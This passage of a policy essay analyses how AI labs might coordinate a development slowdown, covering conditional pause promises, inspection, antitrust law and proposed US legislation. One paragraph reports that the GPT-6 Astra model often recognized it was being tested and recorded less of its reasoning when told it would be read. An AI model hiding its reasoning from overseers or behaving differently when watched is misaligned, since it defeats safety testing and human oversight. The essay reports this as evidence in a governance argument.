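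The deadline may also change what rivals do. If a leader stops for good, a rival can benefit from the reduced danger while catching up. If the leader will resume in six weeks unless others join, a rival that would prefer a joint pause to a race has a reason to decide quickly. A rival that prefers to race whatever happens would not be swayed by the deadline. Six weeks may be too short for a company's board to agree to a pause, and a lab that tried once and failed would find it harder to persuade its investors to allow a second attempt.

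As in Irving's plan, Anthropic moved researchers to safety work when it delayed that November. But Amodei did not ask any named rival to match the delay by a certain date, or say that Anthropic would end the delay early if nobody did. Without such a request, it is hard to tell from the delay whether anyone would have followed.

### Is a promise easier to get than a pause?

Irving thinks it is harder to get a lab to promise to pause if its rivals do than to get it to pause alone. A conditional promise requires a company to make a major decision on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, which companies rarely do. He attributes to Alexander the view that the conditional promise should be at least as easy to get, because a lab willing to pause regardless of its rivals would presumably also be willing to pause if they did.

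A lab can pause alone knowing only what its own staff are doing, but to slow down only if its rivals do, it must also judge what they are doing. For example, a rival might announce that it has stopped its largest training run but continue to hire, buy chips and release models, which it may have trained months ago. The lab's directors would have to judge whether the rival has really slowed down, whether it will continue to, and whether it did so partly to see how they would respond.

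Both of them are partly right. Far more companies will sign a conditional promise to pause than will stop work, since signing doesn't require them to give anything up right away. But Irving is right that the promise does little to determine whether a company will pause. When the condition is met, the company has to make the same difficult decision as a lab that pauses alone, and it has another reason to delay, because it can always ask for better evidence about its rivals.

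Without any promise, though, a pause by one lab may not persuade anyone. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a company that halts alone is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. Irving's plan partly meets the second objection because the halt is short. It does less to meet the first, because a rival might suspect that the lab had finished its big training run and had nothing to lose. The most convincing offer would combine the two approaches, with a lab stopping first and stating in advance exactly what others must do for it to stay stopped.

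### Who has to join?

Labs that promise to slow down only if others do can all fail to slow down, even if every lab means its promise. In a group of five labs, one might slow down regardless, a second once one other lab has, a third once two have, a fourth once three have, and the fifth once four have. All five would then slow down. But if the first lab also waits for one other to move, none of them will. A lab that goes first, as Irving proposes, can therefore matter far more than its market share suggests.

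The labs could also avoid the deadlock by starting together. For example, each could promise to slow down on 1 March if at least three others had signed the same promise by 1 February. The signatures would be public, so the labs could tell whether the condition was met without inspecting each other's data centres. After 1 March, someone would still need to check that the labs had slowed down.

Whether the promises hold also depends on how many rivals each lab requires to slow down. If each of the five labs requires all four others, Meta's refusal releases everyone, but if each requires only three, the other four can slow down without Meta. A promise that refers only to "other leading developers" doesn't specify how many are needed, so any lab can later decide that the missing one was essential.

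Under Alexander's Plan C, Chinese labs need not join the pact, because the careful companies pause only while they are ahead of the nearest lab outside it. A lab that promised to pause only if Chinese labs joined would be promising much less, at least until governments reach an agreement.

### What counts as slowing down?

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, prefers pacing to a pause, but thinks pacing is hard to define because nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a promise to improve models only half as fast would be nearly impossible to enforce. A lab could more easily promise not to do specific things, such as starting a training run above a fixed amount of computing power before an agreed date.

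Even then, a slowdown could be undermined by disagreement over what it covers. Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his November essay that Anthropic had continued its smaller research projects during the pretraining delay, and that they would make up for some but by no means all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Irving's plan allows a lab either to include such research or to leave it out. If one lab stopped everything and another stopped only its big training runs, the stricter lab would have reason to feel cheated, while the other would sincerely believe that it had kept the agreement.

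Irving suggests that a lab should define its own pause. This suits the first lab to pause, which needs to start quickly, better than the labs that follow, which need to know what they are matching. The first lab should therefore publish its definition before it asks others to join.

### Who checks, and how often are they wrong?

A lab could let outsiders, perhaps embedded evaluators, confirm its training dates. A company that sells shares to the public can also make a claim more believable by putting it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches is scornful about the delay but believes, for that reason, that Anthropic did move something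 in its schedule.

Other methods may soon be available. One funder, SFF, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping labs inspect each other, as thezvi noted in *AI #189*.

Mistakes are likely even when everyone is honest, and they add up. If five labs each judge the other four every three months, they make 20 judgements. Say that each judgement has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly finding an honest rival guilty. The chance that all 20 are right is only about 12 per cent, so the arrangement would probably collapse within three months if one suspicion were enough to end it. A single inspector trusted by everyone would make five judgements instead, and the chance of no false alarm would be 59 per cent. The labs could do better still by keeping their own inspectors and each tolerating one suspected cheat among its four rivals. All five would then stay in 76 per cent of the time.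 (These figures assume that the mistakes are independent.)

If labs tolerate one apparent violation of a slowdown agreement, a real cheat can continue. But a slowdown keeps most of its benefit when only one lab holds out, so ending the whole agreement over a false alarm could easily do more harm.

### When does the promise end?

Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's latest delay no longer depends on rivals, but Anthropic can still end it once it is satisfied with its own progress. A lab that wants rivals to match its pause should set firmer terms, such as a date on which the pause ends unless a stated number of them have joined.

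A lab that pauses should also promise to give notice before it resumes, which OpenAI did not do when it restarted training in October. If OpenAI had been required to give 30 days' notice, a rival that had stopped in response could have restarted on the same day and would not have fallen behind by trusting it.

If a rival cheats on a pause by working at half speed, a lab could do the same instead of going straight back to full speed. This would keep its lead roughly constant and leave both going slower than before. Under an all-or-nothing promise, even a small breach would send both labs back to full speed.

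Labs rarely specify any of this. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. Irish Sun's *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high* describes the proposal as a way for leading firms to halt together.

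Suppose all five labs promised to slow down if other leading developers did so in a meaningful and verifiable way. Each could keep racing for years without breaking its word. It could argue that one rival had refused to slow down, that another had merely delayed a release, and that nobody had proved what a third was doing. All three complaints would have had some basis in 2026. A vague promise may still do a little good by making each lab more hopeful that the others will slow down, which matters if they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down if the others do. It can also do harm if governments mistake it for a working agreement and don't intervene.

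### What would they do if everyone else stopped?

Interviewers and critics have tried to find out whether lab leaders would want to slow down if rivals were not a problem. The answers vary a lot.

| Lab leader | What he has said |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Said "I think so" to a pause that every competitor joined (January 2026) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Would prefer that too, but an enforceable agreement is very hard to get (January); a pause is infeasible and undesirable, but labs should pace development (November) |
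| Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI might pace its work together with several other labs; pacing never meant stopping (September) |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause; wrote "Dario is right" in September 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Sees no need for industry-wide coordination (September) |

Hassabis gave the clearest yes, but he was answering a hypothetical question in an interview, and his company has not published the terms on which it would stop. Amodei seems to have moved away from his January answer, though he may only mean that no such agreement is available. According to thezvi, Alexander has asked Amodei to say, if he believes it, that an indefinite pause would be desirable if and only if it included everyone relevant. thezvi suspects Amodei would oppose a full pause even then.

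In *AI #195*, thezvi suggests asking first whether you would ideally want to pause, and only then how to do it. The answer to the first question would be useful because it separates two disagreements. If a lab leader would welcome a pause that included everyone, his objection is about trust and enforcement, and better inspection could change his mind. If he wouldn't want even that pause, no promise from his rivals will persuade him, and it is misleading to blame them for his not slowing down.

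Amodei has made one promise that doesn't mention rivals. He writes that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi asks why he thinks Anthropic would find out in time, which is a fair question given how OpenAI handled uncertain evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez says that Astra recognized around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. If tests can't prove a model safe or dangerous, a promise to stop on proof of danger is worth little. It would be much stricter to promise to stop unless there is good evidence of safety.

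### Safety from second place

Labs that fear losing influence have another objection to slowing down alone. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, made this objection in September when she said, "You can't do safety from second place." *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists the quote among the references for a podcast episode.

Amodei makes a more careful version of the argument. He wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its good practices because they would otherwise lose out. For example, when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

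He concedes that this also works for a lab that is behind, though less powerfully, which contradicts Heck's slogan. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader shows its rivals what is possible, gives them models to learn from and makes their investors impatient.

Anthropic's history suggests that a lab can influence its rivals' safety policies without being in the lead. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months before it had a model that could match OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then adopted very similar policies, OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework the next May. Anthropic's example was not the only influence, because the British government had also asked companies to publish such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

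Bad practices can spread the same way. Anthropic added its footnote about lowering safeguards in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own clauses about rivals within six months. The three companies may have reached the same conclusion independently. But if companies copy the leader's precautions, they probably copy its exceptions too, and a leader that drops a promise gives the others an excuse to do the same.

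The harm from speeding up the field is hard to measure, but suppose one lab's presence at the front made everyone 10 per cent faster. Two years' worth of progress would then take about 21.8 months, and the world would have 2.2 months less to prepare. To justify staying at the front, the lab's influence would have to be worth more than those months. The lab could not recover the time by delaying its own next model by six weeks, because the other labs would keep working. The race is close, so the true effect of one leader may be well below 10 per cent, since others would soon have made the same advances. But a close race also means the lab could drop to second place without giving up much, because it would be only slightly behind.

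thezvi objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor deal. He has doubts about the recruitment story too, since candidates may praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Someone with more faith in the standards could reach the opposite conclusion.

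It is also convenient for an ambitious company to believe that it has to be first because it is the most careful. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that some people in the field want status, have persuaded themselves of this, and influence sincere colleagues, though it describes this account as oversimplified. Outsiders can't read a lab's motives, but they can ask what it would accept in exchange for second place. A lab that wants influence only for the sake of safety should be able to name rules or inspections that would make it willing to let a rival go ahead, and OpenAI named something close to that in 2018.

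Some people doubt that labs should have this choice at all. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns governments against any plan that needs Altman to say yes, because the heads of AI companies will probably fiercely oppose the right plans. That may underestimate how much some people at these companies want to be overruled. Ruxandra Teslo, quoted by thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*, recalls telling a reporter that some people building AI want an external force to stop them but feel that they can't stop on their own.

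## Could an agreement or a law remove the fear?

Some people at AI labs want an outside force to stop them, and an agreement between companies or a law from Congress could do that. To remove a lab's fear of being overtaken, the agreement or law would have to cover every developer that could overtake the lab, expose cheating early, and leave cheaters worse off than if they had complied.

In the two-lab game, if L (the extra loss from a disaster) is 100, a lab gains 18 by racing while its rival slows down. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a lab that cheats, any penalty above 36 will deter it. If they have a 10 per cent chance, the penalty must exceed 180, which is more than leading is worth. At L = 400 neither lab wants to cheat on a slowdown, so they need no penalty, only enough inspection for each to believe that the other has slowed down. Someone who thinks the labs are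 in a prisoner's dilemma should want a law with heavy penalties, while someone who thinks they are in a stag hunt might think good inspectors are enough.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. All five leading labs took part, including Meta.

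Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and see that staff fix any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

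These terms don't limit speed, so a lab could train its next model twice as fast and still comply. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival might never learn what they found. There is no legal penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, and no Chinese developer signed.

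The accord may help with a smaller fear, that careful labs pay for precautions their rivals skip. Paying for expensive monitoring puts OpenAI at less of a disadvantage if Google, Meta and the others pay for it too.

### Inspectors inside the labs

Evaluators embedded in AI labs could provide the early warning that the accord lacks, because they can see a training run begin and outsiders cannot. Amodei wants them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

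Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to these publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a narrower evaluation task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

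OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's September promise of employee-like access, because each evaluator gets only what its assessment needs.

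Both companies chose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have admitted anyone on similar terms by early December.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Anthropic has more than 800 employees for each METR evaluator, so he is probably right about a full safety audit. But confirming that a lab has not started its largest training run is a much smaller job, and six people with access to the right systems could probably do it.

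Nobody has asked Apollo or METR to check, on behalf of rivals, whether a lab has slowed down. Apollo's assessment covers what OpenAI's models might do, so a rival could read all of it without learning whether OpenAI had slowed down. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is closer to what a rival needs, but according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Diario TI, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

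### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. For example, an oil company can decide on its own to pump less, but it can't agree with its rivals to do so. An agreement between AI labs to slow down could break the same rule if a court treats better models as part of what the labs sell.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made that argument on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that slower progress makes subscriptions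 less valuable. They also cite the July statement by lab employees as evidence that the companies began talking months earlier.

The subscribers suing the labs object to private coordination. They don't object if one lab slows down for safety reasons, or if the labs ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Meta is not a defendant, and Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that Zuckerberg's case for leaving safety to liability and competition closely matches the subscribers' case.

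To win, the subscribers must prove an agreement, because companies may legally reach the same decision separately. The public replies to Amodei's essay contained few promises about speed. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models four days after the suit, which makes it harder to show that customers got less. Evidence of private talks about speed would make the case much stronger.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). A judge has since refused the separation, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That decision does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything illegal.

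Antitrust damages for a coordinated slowdown may be small by the labs' standards. Suppose 50 million people paid $20 a month and a three-month slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by a tenth. They would lose $300 million in total. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so the labs could owe $900 million, or about five days of Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year. A court order against further coordination would hinder a slowdown more than the damages would.

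### What antitrust officials have said

Amodei asked the government in September for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious, saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the division, also thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

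A 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity gives officials a model for this. It reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably warn Google about a flaw that lets agents escape from a test. Discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of development are closer to the legal limit, according to Mondaq's analysis, because they affect what companies sell and when. An agreement not to start any large training run before March would carry much more legal risk than sharing a list of security flaws.

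A lab that offers to stay paused if named rivals also pause takes a legal risk, because a court might read the offer as an invitation to form an illegal agreement. A vague endorsement of slowing down is legally safer but does much less to reassure anyone.

Altman was right that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption to admit evaluators, since each lab can do that by itself. But limits on speed would require rivals to agree.

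The labs could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable answer would guide the department's own lawyers and might persuade a judge, but it would not stop customers from suing. Federal agencies can't create a new exemption from antitrust law, so Congress would have to pass one. Congress could instead let an agency set the pace of development, so the labs would not need to agree with each other.

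### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei outlined such a law on 30 November, with five principles. The first would require frontier companies to assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, instead of waiting until its release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.

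Through these three rules, the government would learn what each lab was doing, and the last two would also limit how fast a lab could go. One of those two would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

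Suppose the research for the next model would take 180 days with the old model's help, and the new model makes it 1.5 times as fast. If the lab can use the new model immediately, the research takes 120 days. If it must wait 90 days, it does half the research at the old speed and the rest in 60 days, for a total of 150, which is 30 days longer. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would lengthen the work from 18 days to 99, so the rule slows a lab more when new models speed up research more.

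In the first case, Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait would delay it by less than five days. Amodei is right that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But five days would hardly test whether Anthropic could cope with the law he proposes.

The law's effect depends on what "more capable" means. If it means more capable than the lab's own previous model, leaders and followers both have to wait. If it means more capable than the best model in the industry, a follower that has only caught up doesn't have to wait. In the first example, the leader could then lose 30 days of its lead with each generation, which would make the fear worse.

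The fifth principle would let an agency block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety has not improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no numbers. If safety research stalled, a strict agency could impose something close to a pause, while a lenient one might never use the power.

### How large must a developer be?

The law would apply only to frontier companies, and its threshold might resemble the one in Anthropic's June 2026 framework. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

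The criteria would easily cover Meta but might not cover a newcomer, at least at first. A startup that spent $900 million a year and had no sales would be exempt however capable its model was. Better algorithms would widen this gap in coverage. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability, which would help if the agency kept up with technical progress.

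A large company that publishes its model weights would also have to comply, but most people who download and modify a model would be too small for the law to cover. An American law could probably keep a Chinese company's model off the American market, but it could not stop the company from training the model in China.

Amodei therefore wants to combine these rules with controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. New American rules on remote access have led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, Diario TI reports. Such controls might slow Chinese labs, but do not require them to wait 90 days or admit inspectors. Trump's government has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could warn each side about accidents, but does not limit what either builds.

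### OpenAI's ceiling

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, so that a cautious lab would not lose ground to its rivals.

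OpenAI's Pachocki had suggested common limits eight days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, but he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity does not measure the gains from reasoning, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants other tests.

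A cap on AI capability affects a race differently from a limit on the pace of development. Suppose one lab leads another by four months. If both slow to half speed, the follower takes eight months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader stays ahead. If both must stop at the leader's present level, the follower catches up in four months but cannot pass. The leader then no longer has to fear that a careless rival will build something stronger, though it will probably lose customers.

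The ceiling works only if everyone accepts it. OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves, with no specific role for the government, so it would not bind Meta, a newcomer or a Chinese lab that declined to join. OpenAI also proposes no penalty for exceeding the ceiling, and outsiders could not yet check whether a company had done so. A pact between competitors to hold back their products is also the kind of agreement that most worries antitrust officials.

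In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and urged Congress to pass binding law before it adjourned in December. He wanted independent assessment of frontier models and mandatory reports of serious incidents, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. But OpenAI said the rules should apply only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models and should not restrict open models. That exemption would spare small developers, but a rival with a capable open-weight model could use it too.

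### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stricter law on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid any AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules, after which developers would need approval to deploy such systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

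The ban would apply to every "person or entity", according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A startup would not be exempt for being small. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. An open-weight developer might therefore be responsible for what others could make of its model.

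Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke the law. In the two-lab game with L at 100, a lab that raced alone would expect to earn 85 before counting the harm from a disaster. If it lost all of that when caught, a detection chance of just over 21 per cent would deter it.

This bill, too, would not cover foreign labs. It would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but it would not delay the American pause until other countries joined. People who fear that China would overtake the United States during a pause will see this as the bill's greatest weakness. The definition could also cause trouble, because "most domains" leaves room for argument about how close today's models are to meeting it, and labs would want to know that before they risked prison.

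The table shows whom each arrangement would bind.

| Arrangement | Meta | Newcomers | Open-weight developers | Foreign labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, but no limit on speed and no penalty | No | Only signatories | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes | Once they are large enough | Only large ones | Export controls only |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Only if it agrees | Only if they agree | Only if they agree | Only if they agree |
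| Sanders-Casar ban | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the United States | Export controls and any treaties |

### Who would write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. In an October 2025 post on X, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Critics close to the White House still argue that the leading labs want rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

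Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. He argued that the leading labs, which can afford many lawyers, would write the rules and then keep competitors out. He also objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

Small companies have some reason to worry about how Washington makes these rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the government discussed a voluntary testing framework for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies but kept the text private, and that smaller labs resented this.

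Amodei answers that his law would exempt small companies. That would protect most startups, but not one just large enough to compete. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 5 per cent of a newcomer's $1 billion budget and about 0.04 per cent of the at least $125 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2026. A speed limit could also preserve the present ranking, since a newcomer could no longer catch up by working faster than the leaders. It is harder to argue that a ceiling protects the leaders, because it lets followers catch up.

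Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, which did not publicly accept the coordination plan, told CNBC that the industry's turn towards safety was responsible and not self-interested. The details of the companies' proposals are better evidence than anyone's account of their motives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei now says that states should be free to add stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for harm, which a company seeking only protection would not want. But Diario TI reports that an Anthropic draft bill that became public in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says that, whatever Anthropic's essays say, its lobbying aims for minimal oversight.

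OpenAI's record has a similar gap. In June, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it wanted a federal body to evaluate the most capable models, but "not to approve or block deployments", and it wanted federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. By September it had endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against.

The capture objection is therefore a good reason to keep the labs from writing the thresholds and to publish the rules before they take effect. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, because a law can help the incumbents and still prevent a disaster, and without a law the same few companies decide for themselves how fast to go.

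### Too weak, or too strict to pass?

Other critics think the labs are asking for too little. AI safety experts argue that Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar answered the essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Some lab employees agree with him. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill because he thinks the current path will most likely end in existential catastrophe.

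Amodei rejects a halt, but his proposed law would give regulators the power to block a training run. If regulators were strict, this might hold back the most dangerous systems almost as well as a ban. The critics have reason to doubt that regulators would be strict, because he leaves the thresholds blank and a government that wants fast progress would probably appoint lenient officials.

Trump wants fast progress on AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations in September, in a speech quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Democrats won sweeping victories in November's midterm elections, which improves the chances of some AI law. But Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so even a bill much milder than the Sanders-Casar ban probably needs Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

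His government has restrained a lab at least once. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. But the order did not require Anthropic's rivals to hold back their models. A lab that fears being overtaken would want a limit that also applied to its rivals from the same day.
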